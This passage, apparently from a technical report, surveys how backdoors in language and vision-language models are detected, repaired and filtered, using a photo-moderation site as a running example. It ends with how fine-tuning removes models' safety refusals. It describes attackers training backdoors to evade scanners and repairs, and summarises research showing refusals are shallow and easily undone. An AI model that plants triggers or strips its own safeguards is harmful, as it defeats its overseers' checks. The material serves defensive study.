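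The method gave a clear signal on all eight backdoored text models in the study, but such hints depend on the trigger having a meaning, because an arbitrary string of characters has no related topics that would show up in ordinary prompts. The researchers also deliberately included some groups of prompts close to the triggers, so a checker with a generic set might get fewer hints. The signal was much weaker when the clean model came from a different family than the suspect.

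Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method. These versions worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%, and they conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. However, in the version that still worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, so someone reading only the ten highest-scoring groups would miss it. That version also misfired on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which might give it away.

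The photo site has what this method needs, including a clean public VLM of the same family and thousands of ordinary pictures. But the suspect models in the study were all text models with seven to nine billion parameters. If the stranger's trigger is a faint artificial pattern, the site's pictures may all be too different from it to produce a high score.

Other researchers have tried to find the internal features that respond to a trigger. They train a second, simpler network to break a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Reese and colleagues tried this on two text-only question-answering models, one clean and one backdoored. The trigger changed which features were active in several layers, but so did a harmless control word, so the researchers could not tell whether any feature belonged to the backdoor.

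Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, had more success with text models whose triggers they already knew. The triggers made the models continue English text in French or German. In the main set-up, at a middle layer of the larger model, the features that best separated triggered prompts from other text scored 0.946 for both the French and German triggers, where 1 is perfect. Switching off the selected features there reduced the French responses by up to 38 percentage points but the German ones by only two. Training the second network on extra triggered examples raised both scores to 1 and the French reduction to as much as 79 points. Even so, finding the part of a model that reacts to a trigger may not be enough to repair the model, because that part does not necessarily control the response. A checker who does not know the trigger also cannot run this comparison.

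### Drawing out memorised training examples

Language models memorise some of their training data, and a backdoored model may memorise the examples that planted the backdoor particularly well. A checker can sample many outputs and look for fragments of them. Microsoft's scanner, which the company announced in February 2026, combines this idea with two other signals:

- **Leaked examples.** When the scanner gives the model only the fixed markers that normally surround a conversation, the model tends to reproduce pieces of the data that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
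- **Unusual attention.** When a trigger is present, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Its output also becomes much more predictable, because one response now dominates.
- **Inexact triggers.** Part of the trigger, or a garbled version of it, often works too. In some models a single token was enough.

The scanner collects leaked text and picks the strings that stand out. It then tests how strongly each string produces the three signals and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. The person running it doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's goal, and the scan requires no training.

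Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored text models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It describes the scanner as effective, with a low false-positive rate, but its announcement gives no figures for either. The method works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft had not tried it on multimodal models, so it is unknown whether a VLM would leak anything useful about an image trigger, which it could describe in a text answer but not reproduce.

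The memorised examples may be hard to find. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 short outputs from their Harry Potter model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That output, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, would not itself have triggered the backdoor. At that rate, a checker would need about 1,530 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one related example, and would still have to recognise it.

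That test used plain sampling rather than Microsoft's full scanner, so it does not show that the scanner would have failed. The backdoor was also difficult to detect because it had no fixed trigger phrase and could respond with any of 30 quotations. When the researchers ranked the 512 outputs with their own activation score, the related output came second. Sampling and activation scores may therefore work better together than separately.

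Tanveer found a sharper limit by running a similar leak test on two backdoored versions of a Llama text model. The version backdoored by fine-tuning produced the attacker's phrase in 31 of 39 outputs, but never the trigger. The version backdoored by editing its weights produced neither, perhaps because direct editing leaves no training examples for the model to memorise. However, this result comes from only one edited model, and another edited version behaved differently in the leak test.

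### A scanner that combines several tests

Since each test misses some backdoors, a checker might hope to do better by combining them. Tanveer's scanner for text models does this in five steps:

1. If the original model is available, it compares the weights.
2. It tries out rare and special tokens as possible triggers.
3. It looks for unusual activations.
4. It puts the suspicious tokens into realistic conversations and searches the answers for dangerous content, such as a request to run a program. It does not carry out any of these requests.
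5. It gives a verdict of "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". Only dangerous content in the answers can lead to "backdoored".

Tanveer ran the scanner on 22 models, five of them backdoored. It labelled four of the backdoored models "backdoored" and often recovered useful evidence. In one model, it found six tokens that each triggered a request to open the calculator. It labelled the fifth backdoored model and all 17 clean models "suspicious", and it did not label any model "clean".

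A "backdoored" verdict from this scanner is therefore informative, but a "suspicious" one is nearly meaningless. Tanveer also refined the rules on some of the same models, so the scanner could perform worse on new ones. Even without that problem, 17 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The scanner labeled none of them "backdoored", but its true false-alarm rate for that label could still be as high as 16%.

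The scanner would not suit the photo site even if it could handle pictures. It searches for answers that request a dangerous action, so it would miss a wrong "pass", which looks exactly like a correct one.

### What an alarm means

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a model hub scans 10,000 models, of which 10 contain a backdoor. Its scanner catches 80% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would then flag 8 backdoored models and about 100 clean ones.

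| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Clean | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 108 | about 9,892 | 10,000 |

Only 8 of the 108 alarms are real, or about 7%. In general, if *p* is the share of models with a backdoor, *c* the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of clean models that it wrongly flags:

share of alarms that are real = *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

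The false-alarm rate matters so much because nearly all the models are harmless. With TokenScanner's measured rates and the same 10 backdoored files in 10,000, the hub would catch nearly all the backdoored files but also flag about 1,094 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. The hub could still identify the real ones by trying the suggested words, so a test that names a possible trigger is more useful than its error rates suggest.

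A second test on the flagged models would also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about one clean model and six of the eight backdoored models that the first test caught. The mistakes may not be independent, though, because an unusual but harmless fine-tune could trigger both tests.

The same arithmetic applies to the photo site, even though it is not scanning a hub. If the engineer thinks that about one in 1,000 models like the stranger's has a backdoor, an alarm from this scanner raises the probability to only 7%. If the engineer already has grounds for suspicion, such as a false description of the training, the starting estimate might be one in ten. An alarm would then raise the probability to 90%, and a clean result would lower it to about 2%. Nobody knows the true starting figure, because there are no reliable counts of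 backdoored models in circulation.

The site can act without being sure. If it rejects a clean model, it loses some speed or convenience and can use the public VLM instead, but if it installs a backdoored one, anyone who knows the trigger can post forbidden pictures. Even a 7% chance of a backdoor is probably enough reason to reject the stranger's model, or at least to attempt a repair before using it. The hub, however, would punish about 100 honest publishers to catch eight backdoors if it deleted every flagged model.

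The engineer's best options for testing the stranger's VLM are a trigger search aimed at "pass", with the public VLM as a control, and an audit of the weights by an AI agent. Neither has well-established error rates for fine-tuned VLMs, so the engineer cannot put reliable numbers into the formula. A clear positive result, such as a faint pattern that reverses nearly every verdict on the stranger's model but few on the public one, would still be strong evidence of a backdoor. If both tests find nothing, the engineer should be only slightly more confident that the model is clean.

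### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners will not remove all of this uncertainty. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can detect some backdoors, including tests that nobody has invented yet. A test is efficient if its computing time does not grow explosively as the problem gets larger. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same kind of assumption.

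One proof shows that if digital signatures are infeasible to forge, a tester who can only send inputs and read the answers cannot feasibly detect a certain kind of backdoor. The altered model behaves normally unless the input carries a hidden signature that only the attacker can produce. The tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that exposes the difference, however many inputs they try. The proof applies to a very wide range of models, but someone who can read the weights or the code might notice the part that checks signatures.

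The stronger proofs cover a tester who can read every weight. They apply to simple networks in which many weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a hidden structure. Inspecting the weights does not help the tester, because telling the replacements from random numbers would require solving one of the hard problems.

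A VLM differs from those networks because its developers train most or all of its layers. The stronger proofs do not show that anyone could hide a backdoor so perfectly in a VLM. The theorem is therefore no reason to skip testing, but it does rule out a scanner that could certify any model, whatever its design, as free of backdoors.

The proofs also assume that the tester has no trusted copy of the same model. They therefore don't apply when someone republishes a public VLM and claims to have changed nothing, because the tester can compare it with the original. They could apply in principle to the stranger's fine-tune, since the photo site has no trusted version of it to compare with.

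## Removing a backdoor or blocking it while the model runs

After detecting a possible backdoor in the stranger's model, the photo site can discard the model, repair its weights, or run it behind a filter that checks each query for signs of a trigger.

Discarding the model is the only option certain to remove the backdoor. It requires no knowledge of the trigger, but the site loses any benefit of the stranger's training. That loss is small when a trusted alternative exists, as it does here. It is larger for a company that finds altered examples in its dataset after spending months fine-tuning a VLM.

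A repair keeps most of that training and adds no computation once the model is running, but it is hard to tell whether it worked. Researchers can measure the attack success rate (ASR) after a repair because they planted the backdoor themselves, whereas the site may not know the trigger.

A filter doesn't change the weights, so an operator can add or remove it at any time, and its alerts may show which users are sending triggers. But it slows down queries, and the backdoor stays in the model file, so anyone who runs the model without the filter is still exposed.

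### How OrthoPurify repairs the weights

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes OrthoPurify, a repair method that removed every backdoor in the paper's main tests on VLMs. The method requires the original weights of the public model that the suspect model started from.

A model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Fine-tuning adds an update to each matrix. The update changes the matrix's output a lot for some combinations of incoming numbers and hardly at all for others. Each combination is called a direction, and singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, ranks directions by how much the update changes the output.

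Yang and colleagues compared the main directions of backdoored and honest updates. Most differed by less than 30°, but in all six attacks, one direction in the backdoored update was more than 70° from anything in the honest update. They concluded that a backdoor takes over a few directions that training would otherwise have used for the task. The two kinds of update were almost the same size, so measuring size would not have exposed the backdoor.

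The photo site has no honest version of the stranger's fine-tune, but a rough substitute is enough. The repair has five steps:

1. Subtract the original weights from the suspect weights to get the suspect update.
2. Train the original model for a few steps on a small set of clean examples, and subtract the original weights again to get a clean update.
3. Find the ten strongest directions in each update.
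4. Measure the angles between the two sets. An angle of 0° means that both updates use a direction, and 90° means that the clean one does not use it at all. Mark every direction in the suspect update that is more than 50° from the clean set.
5. Remove the marked directions from the suspect update and leave the rest.

In symbols, *D* is a matrix whose columns are the marked directions, and *D*ᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped:

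Δ = *W*(suspect) − *W*(original)

*W*(repaired) = *W*(suspect) − Δ*DD*ᵀ

A tiny example shows what the subtraction does. Suppose that the update to a 2-by-2 matrix is [[2, 3], [1, 4]], where each inner bracket is a row, and that step 4 has marked the direction (0, 1). Then:

*DD*ᵀ = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

Δ*DD*ᵀ = [[0, 3], [0, 4]]

Δ − Δ*DD*ᵀ = [[2, 0], [1, 0]]

For inputs *a* and *b*, the update originally added 2*a* + 3*b* to one output and *a* + 4*b* to the other. After the repair, it adds only 2*a* and *a*. If the trigger worked by making *b* large, the update no longer passes that signal on. The matrix still uses *b*, but only through the weights the original developer trained.

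The clean training in step 2 can be very short because the main directions of an update settle early, and further training mostly makes the update larger. Yang and colleagues compared the directions marked after two training steps with those found using a fully trained honest model. The similarity was above 0.97, where 1 means identical.

The choice of directions mattered. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions left an average attack success rate (ASR) of between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack. Removing the directions that best matched clean training left an ASR of up to 93% and made the model's captions worse.

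### Results beside older repairs

The main experiments used two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and two tasks, captioning and answering questions about photographs. The researchers planted backdoors with six attacks, including TrojVLM and VLOOD, by fine-tuning the connector. They then repaired each model with 64 clean examples. Across all 24 combinations of model, task and attack, the ASR was 82% to 100% before the repair and 0% afterwards. Each test used 512 pictures, so a true rate of up to about 0.6% could have gone unnoticed in any one test.

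Yang and colleagues ran four older repair methods on the same models. The table gives the range of ASR that remained after each method, across the six attacks and both tasks. The times are for one attack on LLaVA.

| Repair | How it works | Clean examples | Computing time | ASR left in LLaVA | ASR left in Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | Trains the suspect model further on clean data | 1,000 | 25 minutes | 28–99% | 0–96% |
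| Fine-pruning | Removes units that are inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes | 1,000 | 29 minutes | 0–98% | 0–99.8% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | Disturbs the weights to find sensitive units, then removes them | 500 (128 for Qwen3-VL) | 2.6 hours | 0.2–99% | 95–100% |
| Channel pruning | Removes channels with unusually large weights | None | No GPU time | 1–94% | 93–100% |
| OrthoPurify | Removes directions that clean training does not use | 64 | 46 seconds | 0% | 0% |

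The older methods sometimes worked, but not predictably. Fine-pruning cut the success rate of one attack on LLaVA's captions to 0.6% but left another's at 87%. An engineer who did not know which attack had been used could not predict whether fine-pruning would work.

Some repairs lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by badly damaging the model. Fine-tuning on clean data cut the ASR of one backdoor in Qwen3-VL to 0.2%, but the model's score on ordinary questions fell from 83.6 to 8.7. Tests of a repair should therefore measure both.

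The four older methods failed because they barely weakened the update along the directions that carried the backdoor. Each left at least 93% of the update's strength along those directions, while OrthoPurify left at most 17%. The older methods were designed for image classifiers, and Yang and colleagues made their own adaptations for VLMs, so versions developed for VLMs might do better.

OrthoPurify can also lower a model's scores on ordinary questions, though usually not by much. The changes ranged from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The largest loss was in LLaVA backdoored with the VLOOD attack, where OrthoPurify lowered the score from 70.2 to 61.4.

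The researchers also tested OrthoPurify as a precaution on four models fine-tuned without a backdoor. Three scored slightly higher afterwards, while the fourth fell from 71.0 to 66.9 on questions. The paper calls such losses negligible, but they might matter to a site that needs accurate verdicts. OrthoPurify marked some directions for removal in all four models, so a mismatched direction is not evidence of a backdoor. The method therefore cannot replace tests for detecting one.

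### Attackers who expect the repair

Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about OrthoPurify and trains the backdoor to avoid it. At the default threshold of 50°, this attacker usually succeeded. In the disguised versions that still worked, 91% to 96% of triggered pictures produced the attacker's output even after the repair.

In this test, up to 25% of the pictures with the trigger still activated the backdoor at a threshold of 30°, but none did at the stricter threshold of 20°. When the attacker disguised the backdoor more heavily, it stopped working even without a repair. A different way of evading the method had an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 7.6% at the default threshold.

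The defender does not know whether the attacker has prepared for the repair, and cannot tell from the model's output on ordinary pictures whether the repair worked. It is therefore safer to start with the strict threshold of 20° and relax it only if the model performs worse on clean inputs. In tests on one kind of backdoor in one model, the strict threshold changed the captioning score by between −8.5 and +5.4 points. It may not be strict enough for other backdoors or models.

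### Where OrthoPurify may not work

OrthoPurify, like any method that compares a model with its original, requires a trusted original. Yang and colleagues tested it only on backdoors made by training, and a handcrafted edit or an editing method such as BadEdit may leave a different pattern in the update. OrthoPurify also does not examine program code.

Within those limits, the repair also worked on backdoors that weren't confined to the connector. When the researchers used two of the attacks to fine-tune all 7 billion parameters of LLaVA, the repair still reduced the ASR of both to 0%. It was slightly less effective against BadVision, the attack on the vision encoder, reducing the ASR from 96.9% to 6.8%. The attacker's output also appeared on 2.7% of pictures without the trigger, so the backdoor may not account for all of the remaining 6.8%.

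The clean examples do not have to match the stranger's training data closely. The repair still reduced the success rate of both attacks in that test to 0% when the examples used pictures from another source or came from a different task. Its effect on the captioning score was less predictable. In one case the score fell from 121.5 to 111.8, whereas matching examples had raised it to 125.9.

It is less clear how well the method would protect a moderation model. In the main tests, the attacker's output was always the same sentence, which had nothing to do with describing a picture. On the photo site, the attacker wants "pass", an answer the model also gives to thousands of innocent pictures. A backdoor that produces an ordinary answer might use directions closer to those of clean training. The nearest evidence is a test on CLIP, used as an image classifier, in which the attacker's output was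 presumably an ordinary label. The ASR fell from 95.3% to 0% with no loss of accuracy. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one attack on one model, which does not generate text.

### Filters that watch the model's attention

If the site cannot repair the model, it can try to stop triggers from working. Several filters do this by analyzing attention, the part of a model's calculation that determines how much each image patch or word contributes to the next piece of the answer.

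Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* that triggers divert attention from the question to the image. In the middle layers of a VLM, the words of the question normally receive more attention than the image. When a trigger was present, the image received more, and the patches that gained attention were the ones containing the trigger.

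Their filter, CleanSight, calculates a ratio at many points in a few middle layers:

*S* = attention to the image patches ÷ attention to the words of the question

The operator first records these ratios for about 200 clean examples, which gives a normal average *μ* and spread *σ* at each point. The filter then measures how far a new query is from normal:

distance = √(sum over all points of ((*S* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*)²)

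If the distance exceeds that of 99% of the clean examples, CleanSight treats the query as triggered. It then makes the later layers ignore the patches that receive unusually high attention, so the model answers from the rest of the picture.

CleanSight cut the attack success rate in LLaVA-1.5-7B from 92–100% to at most 4.7% across six attacks and four datasets. In Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, it cut the rate to 0% for three attacks and lowered scores on ordinary questions by at most 2.6 points.

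The filter wrongly flagged between 1% and 7% of ordinary queries in one set of tests. With only ten clean examples instead of 200, the false-alarm rate rose to almost 20%. A false alarm can make the model's answer worse because the filter hides patches of a clean picture. When Zhang and colleagues made the filter hide patches in every picture, one model's score fell from about 63 to 52.

Altering the picture itself is much less effective. Zhang and colleagues tested five methods, from blurring the picture to rebuilding it with an image generator. On one set of questions, blurring left the ASR above 98% for every attack, while the best method left it between 7% and 95%, depending on the attack. Randomly discarding 90% of the image patches inside the model also left the backdoors working nearly every time. Shrinking or blurring uploads probably wouldn't disable a trigger on the photo site.

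CleanSight held up fairly well when attackers trained their backdoors to hide the attention signal, with the attacks succeeding at most 7.4% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has changed only the parts meant for fine-tuning, because anyone can compare the other parts with the official release. They did not test CleanSight against an altered vision encoder like BadVision's, which causes the rest of the model to process the whole picture as if it were a different one. Such an encoder might not draw unusual attention to any patch.

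### Removing suspicious patches and answering again

PurMM, another attention filter, does not need any clean examples. Jiang, Liang and colleagues observed in *PurMM* (2026) that attention to a trigger is much stronger in a model's deeper layers than in its early ones. Their method runs the model on the picture once, groups the image patches by how much attention they receive, and selects the group with the most attention in each layer. Of the selected patches, it singles out those that are at or next to the ones selected in the deeper layers. It then sets the numbers for those patches to zero and has the model answer again.

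The table shows results for a small patch trigger in two VLMs. The datasets contain science questions (ScienceQA), questions about diagrams (IconQA) and photographs to caption (Flickr30k).

| Model and dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean score before | Clean score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 99.6% | 0.8% | 87.3 | 84.6 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 84.4% | 4.0% | 82.3 | 80.1 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 83.0% | 5.4% | 71.2 | 66.2 |
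| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.5% | 8.5% | 97.9 | 90.3 |
| InternVL, IconQA | 93.1% | 31.5% | 97.2 | 93.9 |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 85.5% | 27.3% | 47.8 | 46.2 |

PurMM worked well on LLaVA but left a usable backdoor in InternVL on two of the three datasets. A trigger that works 30% of the time is still usable because an uploader needs only a few attempts. PurMM also removes patches from clean images, which probably explains the lower scores on them.

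When the filter works, the model usually gives the right answer instead of just avoiding the wrong one. On ScienceQA, LLaVA answered 83.9% of triggered questions correctly after the filter, almost as many as it did without a trigger. On the photo site, the model would flag a forbidden picture despite the trigger. But Jiang and colleagues tested only triggers confined to small areas, so their results are little evidence of how well the filter handles a faint change to the whole picture.

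### What TrojVLM revealed about the filters

Yang and colleagues compared both filters with OrthoPurify on the same backdoored LLaVA models, using the filters' official code. The attacks were BadNet, which replaces the whole answer, and TrojVLM, which inserts a phrase into an otherwise normal caption.

| Defence | ASR left, BadNet | ASR left, TrojVLM | Time per query | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
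| None | 99.4% | 100% | 1.5 seconds | – |
| PurMM | 0% | 50.0% | 4.7 seconds | 219% |
| CleanSight | 0% | 11.7% | 2.2 seconds | 50% |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 0% | 1.5 seconds | 0% |

The researchers suggest that TrojVLM is harder to catch because the model still has to attend to the rest of the image to write the caption, so the trigger disturbs its attention less. An attacker who wants only a small change in an otherwise normal answer may therefore be more likely to get past an attention filter.

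CleanSight's paper reported a 0% ASR for TrojVLM on the same captioning dataset and the same type of model. The two papers share several authors, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the difference. One possible cause is that the CleanSight experiments altered half of the training examples, while the later comparison altered a tenth. Lighter poisoning may leave a weaker signal, although CleanSight worked well against three other attacks with lighter poisoning.

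If the photo site handled 100,000 uploads a day at these speeds, CleanSight would add about 20 hours of GPU time every day and PurMM about 90. OrthoPurify runs only once and takes less than a minute. The measurements are for captions, and one-word verdicts would take less time with or without a filter.

### Scrambling the question

A simpler filter uses only the model's answers. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* that a triggered model gives the attacker's answer whatever the question is. Their method, Trap on Text, sends each picture to the model twice, once with the real question and once with every word replaced at random.

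The nonsense question should change the answer and make the model less certain if the picture is ordinary, but should have little effect on either if the picture is triggered. The filter therefore treats a picture as triggered if the two answers share a phrase and the model's entropy barely changes between the two runs. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is low when the model assigns one next word a much higher probability than the others and high when it assigns many words about the same probability.

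In LLaVA and InternVL, Trap on Text reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from at least 91% to at most 0.3%, with no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. It worked against both small patches and a pattern covering the whole picture. The ASR was higher, at up to 4.8%, when only 1% of the training examples were altered, and up to 4.5% when Rong and colleagues tested attackers who varied the wording of the output or added a word to the trigger.

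The operator needs the probabilities behind each answer, but not the weights, the original model or any clean examples. The second run roughly doubles the computation per picture. A text-only trigger would probably go undetected, because scrambling the question also removes the trigger.

Trap on Text may also be a poor fit for the photo site. Its tests used a fixed refusal sentence, which is easy to recognise when it appears twice, but the site's model answers in one word. The filter will never flag a verdict if it requires a longer shared phrase, and it may flag innocent pictures if it accepts a single word, because a model trained to answer "pass" or "block" might answer "pass" to a nonsense question. The site would have to measure how often this happens on its old uploads before relying on the filter.

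### Cleaning the training data

A company that fine-tunes models on other people's data can check that data for altered examples before releasing the models. The photo site cannot do this for the stranger's model because it has only the weights, but it could if it trained a model on outside data.

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, developed a cleaning method called Believe Your Eyes. The trainer fine-tunes a model on the suspect data, backdoor and all, and then runs it on the same examples. For each picture, the method measures how widely the model's attention is spread over the image patches. If *a* is the share of attention that a patch receives, then:

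*H* = −(sum over all patches of *a* × log *a*)

If four patches each receive a quarter of the attention, *H* is 1.39. If one patch receives 97% and the other three receive 1% each, *H* is 0.17. The method finds the layers in which the examples form two distinct groups, one with high values and one with low. It discards the examples in the low group, and the trainer fine-tunes again on the rest.

The paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) close to zero and little loss of ordinary performance. The method needs no clean examples, but the trainer has to fine-tune twice and run the model on the whole dataset in between.

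It relies on the trigger attracting attention to a small area. *TCAP* (2026) points out that other triggers may not do this. If a pattern covers the whole picture, attention can remain spread out and *H* looks normal. *TCAP* instead proposes measuring how the model divides its attention between the system's instructions, the picture and the user's question. According to the paper, altered examples disturb this balance whatever the trigger looks like.

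### Rewriting the answers instead of deleting the examples

Removing the altered examples is not enough if the trainer keeps the model that already learned from them. Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*. This newer kind of model starts with a blank answer and fills in the words over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right.

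The researchers compared their method with a simulated perfect filter, which deleted every altered example before they retrained on the rest. In LLaDA-V, one of the two models they tested, the attack success rate was still 95.0% for refusals, 74.5% for added text and 78.5% for calling a dog a boat. In the other model, LaViDa, the corresponding rates were 59.5%, 0% and 26.0%. The retraining must have continued from the backdoored model, since clean examples alone would not have put a backdoor into the original model. After cleaning a dataset, a trainer should therefore restart from the original weights.

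The method that Wan and colleagues propose, DiSP, keeps the altered pictures and replaces their answers. It has three stages:

1. For each training picture, estimate how much the model's answer depends on each image patch.
2. Hide the most influential patches, 30% of them in LLaDA-V and 50% in LaViDa, and have the backdoored model write a new answer. If the trigger is among the hidden patches, the new answer will usually be a normal one.
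3. Fine-tune the model on the complete pictures with the new answers.

The last stage teaches the model to respond normally to pictures that still contain the trigger, which deletion cannot do. DiSP reduced the ASR from between 90% and 98.5% to at most 1.5% in both models and for all three goals. Scores on a general benchmark fell by at most about a third of a point. Each ASR was measured on 200 triggered pictures, so 1.5% means three pictures. Hiding patches at random instead left an ASR of at least 88%.

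DiSP adds no time per query after the repair, but it needs the poisoned training data, including examples that contain the trigger. It also uses the way diffusion language models learn to fill in missing pieces. Wan and colleagues did not test it on ordinary VLMs such as LLaVA or Qwen3-VL.

### What the photo site should do after an alarm

Suppose the engineer's trigger search has found a faint pattern that makes the stranger's model pass 490 of 500 forbidden pictures, while the public VLM still flags nearly all of them. The site should not use the stranger's model and should screen uploads with the public VLM instead. If the stranger's model was already running, the engineer should also recheck the pictures it passed.

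In the long term, it is probably best to discard the stranger's model. OrthoPurify requires the original weights and some clean examples, and a site that has both can fine-tune the public VLM itself. The result may be less accurate than the stranger's model, but the site will have chosen all the fine-tuning examples.

A repair is worth trying only if the stranger's model is much better than anything the site can train. In that case the engineer could:

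1. Set aside 64 labelled uploads for the repair and keep the others for testing.
2. Run OrthoPurify on every part that differs from the public VLM, with the strict 20° threshold.
3. Check accuracy on the remaining labelled uploads, and relax the threshold only if the loss is unacceptable.
4. Add the suspected trigger to the same 500 forbidden pictures and count how many the repaired model passes.
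5. Repeat the trigger search from the beginning.

If the repaired model passes no more of the 500 pictures with the trigger than without it, the repair has disabled that trigger. Other triggers may still work, which is the reason for the new search.

If an audit of the weights suggested a backdoor but did not identify its trigger, the engineer cannot directly measure whether the repair worked. This makes the case for discarding the model stronger.

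The site could also run CleanSight on the repaired model as a second defence, using 200 of its labelled uploads to establish what is normal. Sending flagged pictures to a human moderator would be safer than trusting the model's second answer, but at 100,000 uploads a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% to 7% would mean 1,000 to 7,000 unnecessary reviews a day. The filter would also use up some of the time saved by the model's quick verdicts, which were the main reason to consider it.

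## Removing a model's safeguards by changing its weights

Someone who removes the safeguards from their own copy of a model will not install a filter or run a repair that restores them, so the developer has to put any defence in place before release.

### Why refusals are easy to undo

A language model learns most of what it knows from an enormous amount of text. Its developer then trains it to refuse harmful requests, which changes how it responds but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that people who fine-tune a model for harmful purposes often just remove its refusals without teaching it anything new.

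A model's refusals are also fairly shallow. According to research summarised in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and depends on a small share of the parameters. Further training also tends to move the model back towards what it learned from the much larger dataset used before safety training.

VLMs have an additional weakness because much of their safety comes from a language model trained on text. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites evidence that teaching a language model to follow instructions about images weakens its refusals, although modest extra safety training can restore them. Images can also reach the language model in a form that does not activate its safety mechanism.

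Many developers publish a separate filter program that checks requests and answers. Users cannot avoid the filter when a company runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that filters still prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users.

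### Evidence from models that handle images and sound

There is little evidence on VLMs. *Compositional Unalignment* (November 2026) cites only one earlier demonstration, *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026). Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma 3, a VLM with four billion parameters, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They then asked it unrelated questions, and another model scored the worst of three answers from 0 (harmless) to 100.

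The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on questions with pictures, but reached only 41.2 on text-only questions. With the smallest LoRA file tried, the text-only score was 1.2, even though answers about pictures had clearly become worse. A developer who tested that model only with text might have concluded that it was still safe. Further training on harmless examples reduced the damage but did not remove it.

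These scores measure harmful answers to ordinary questions, so they don't show how often the model would help with a harmful request. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) gives a more direct figure. Its VLM failed to refuse 0.38% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 45.38% afterwards, although fine-tuning changed only the language model. Some of those answers may have been useless, so the share that really helped could be lower.

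Harmless training data can weaken safeguards too. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three models that answer spoken questions on harmless recordings. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful spoken requests after fine-tuning on randomly chosen recordings. The ranges cover three amounts of training data.

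| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on harmless recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 2.9–32.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9–24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2–12.3% |

The study's highest figure, 87%, came from Kimi-Audio after the researchers selected harmless recordings that resembled harmful ones. An honest user is unlikely to assemble such a set by chance, so the table is a better guide to accidental damage.

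The audio encoders did not change during this training, so the damage must have been in the language model. Roh and colleagues found that the models still recognised harmful requests internally but no longer refused them. Training on recordings that were unlike such requests, or adding a written safety instruction when the model runs, cut compliance with harmful requests to nearly zero. Both remedies depend on the user wanting a safe model.

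This matters to the photo site if it fine-tunes the public VLM on its own uploads. Weaker refusals would do little harm in a system that only answers "pass" or "block". If the site later used the same model in a public chatbot, the engineer would need to test its refusals again, with pictures as well as text.

Developers often try to erase an image generator's ability to draw a particular thing. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the erasure survives fine-tuning. They used several methods to erase guns from an older version of Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned each resulting model on four photographs of a dog. The table shows how often the models produced a gun, first with standard test prompts and then with prompts designed to recover the erased concept.

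| Erasure method | Standard prompts, before | Standard prompts, after | Recovery prompts, before | Recovery prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

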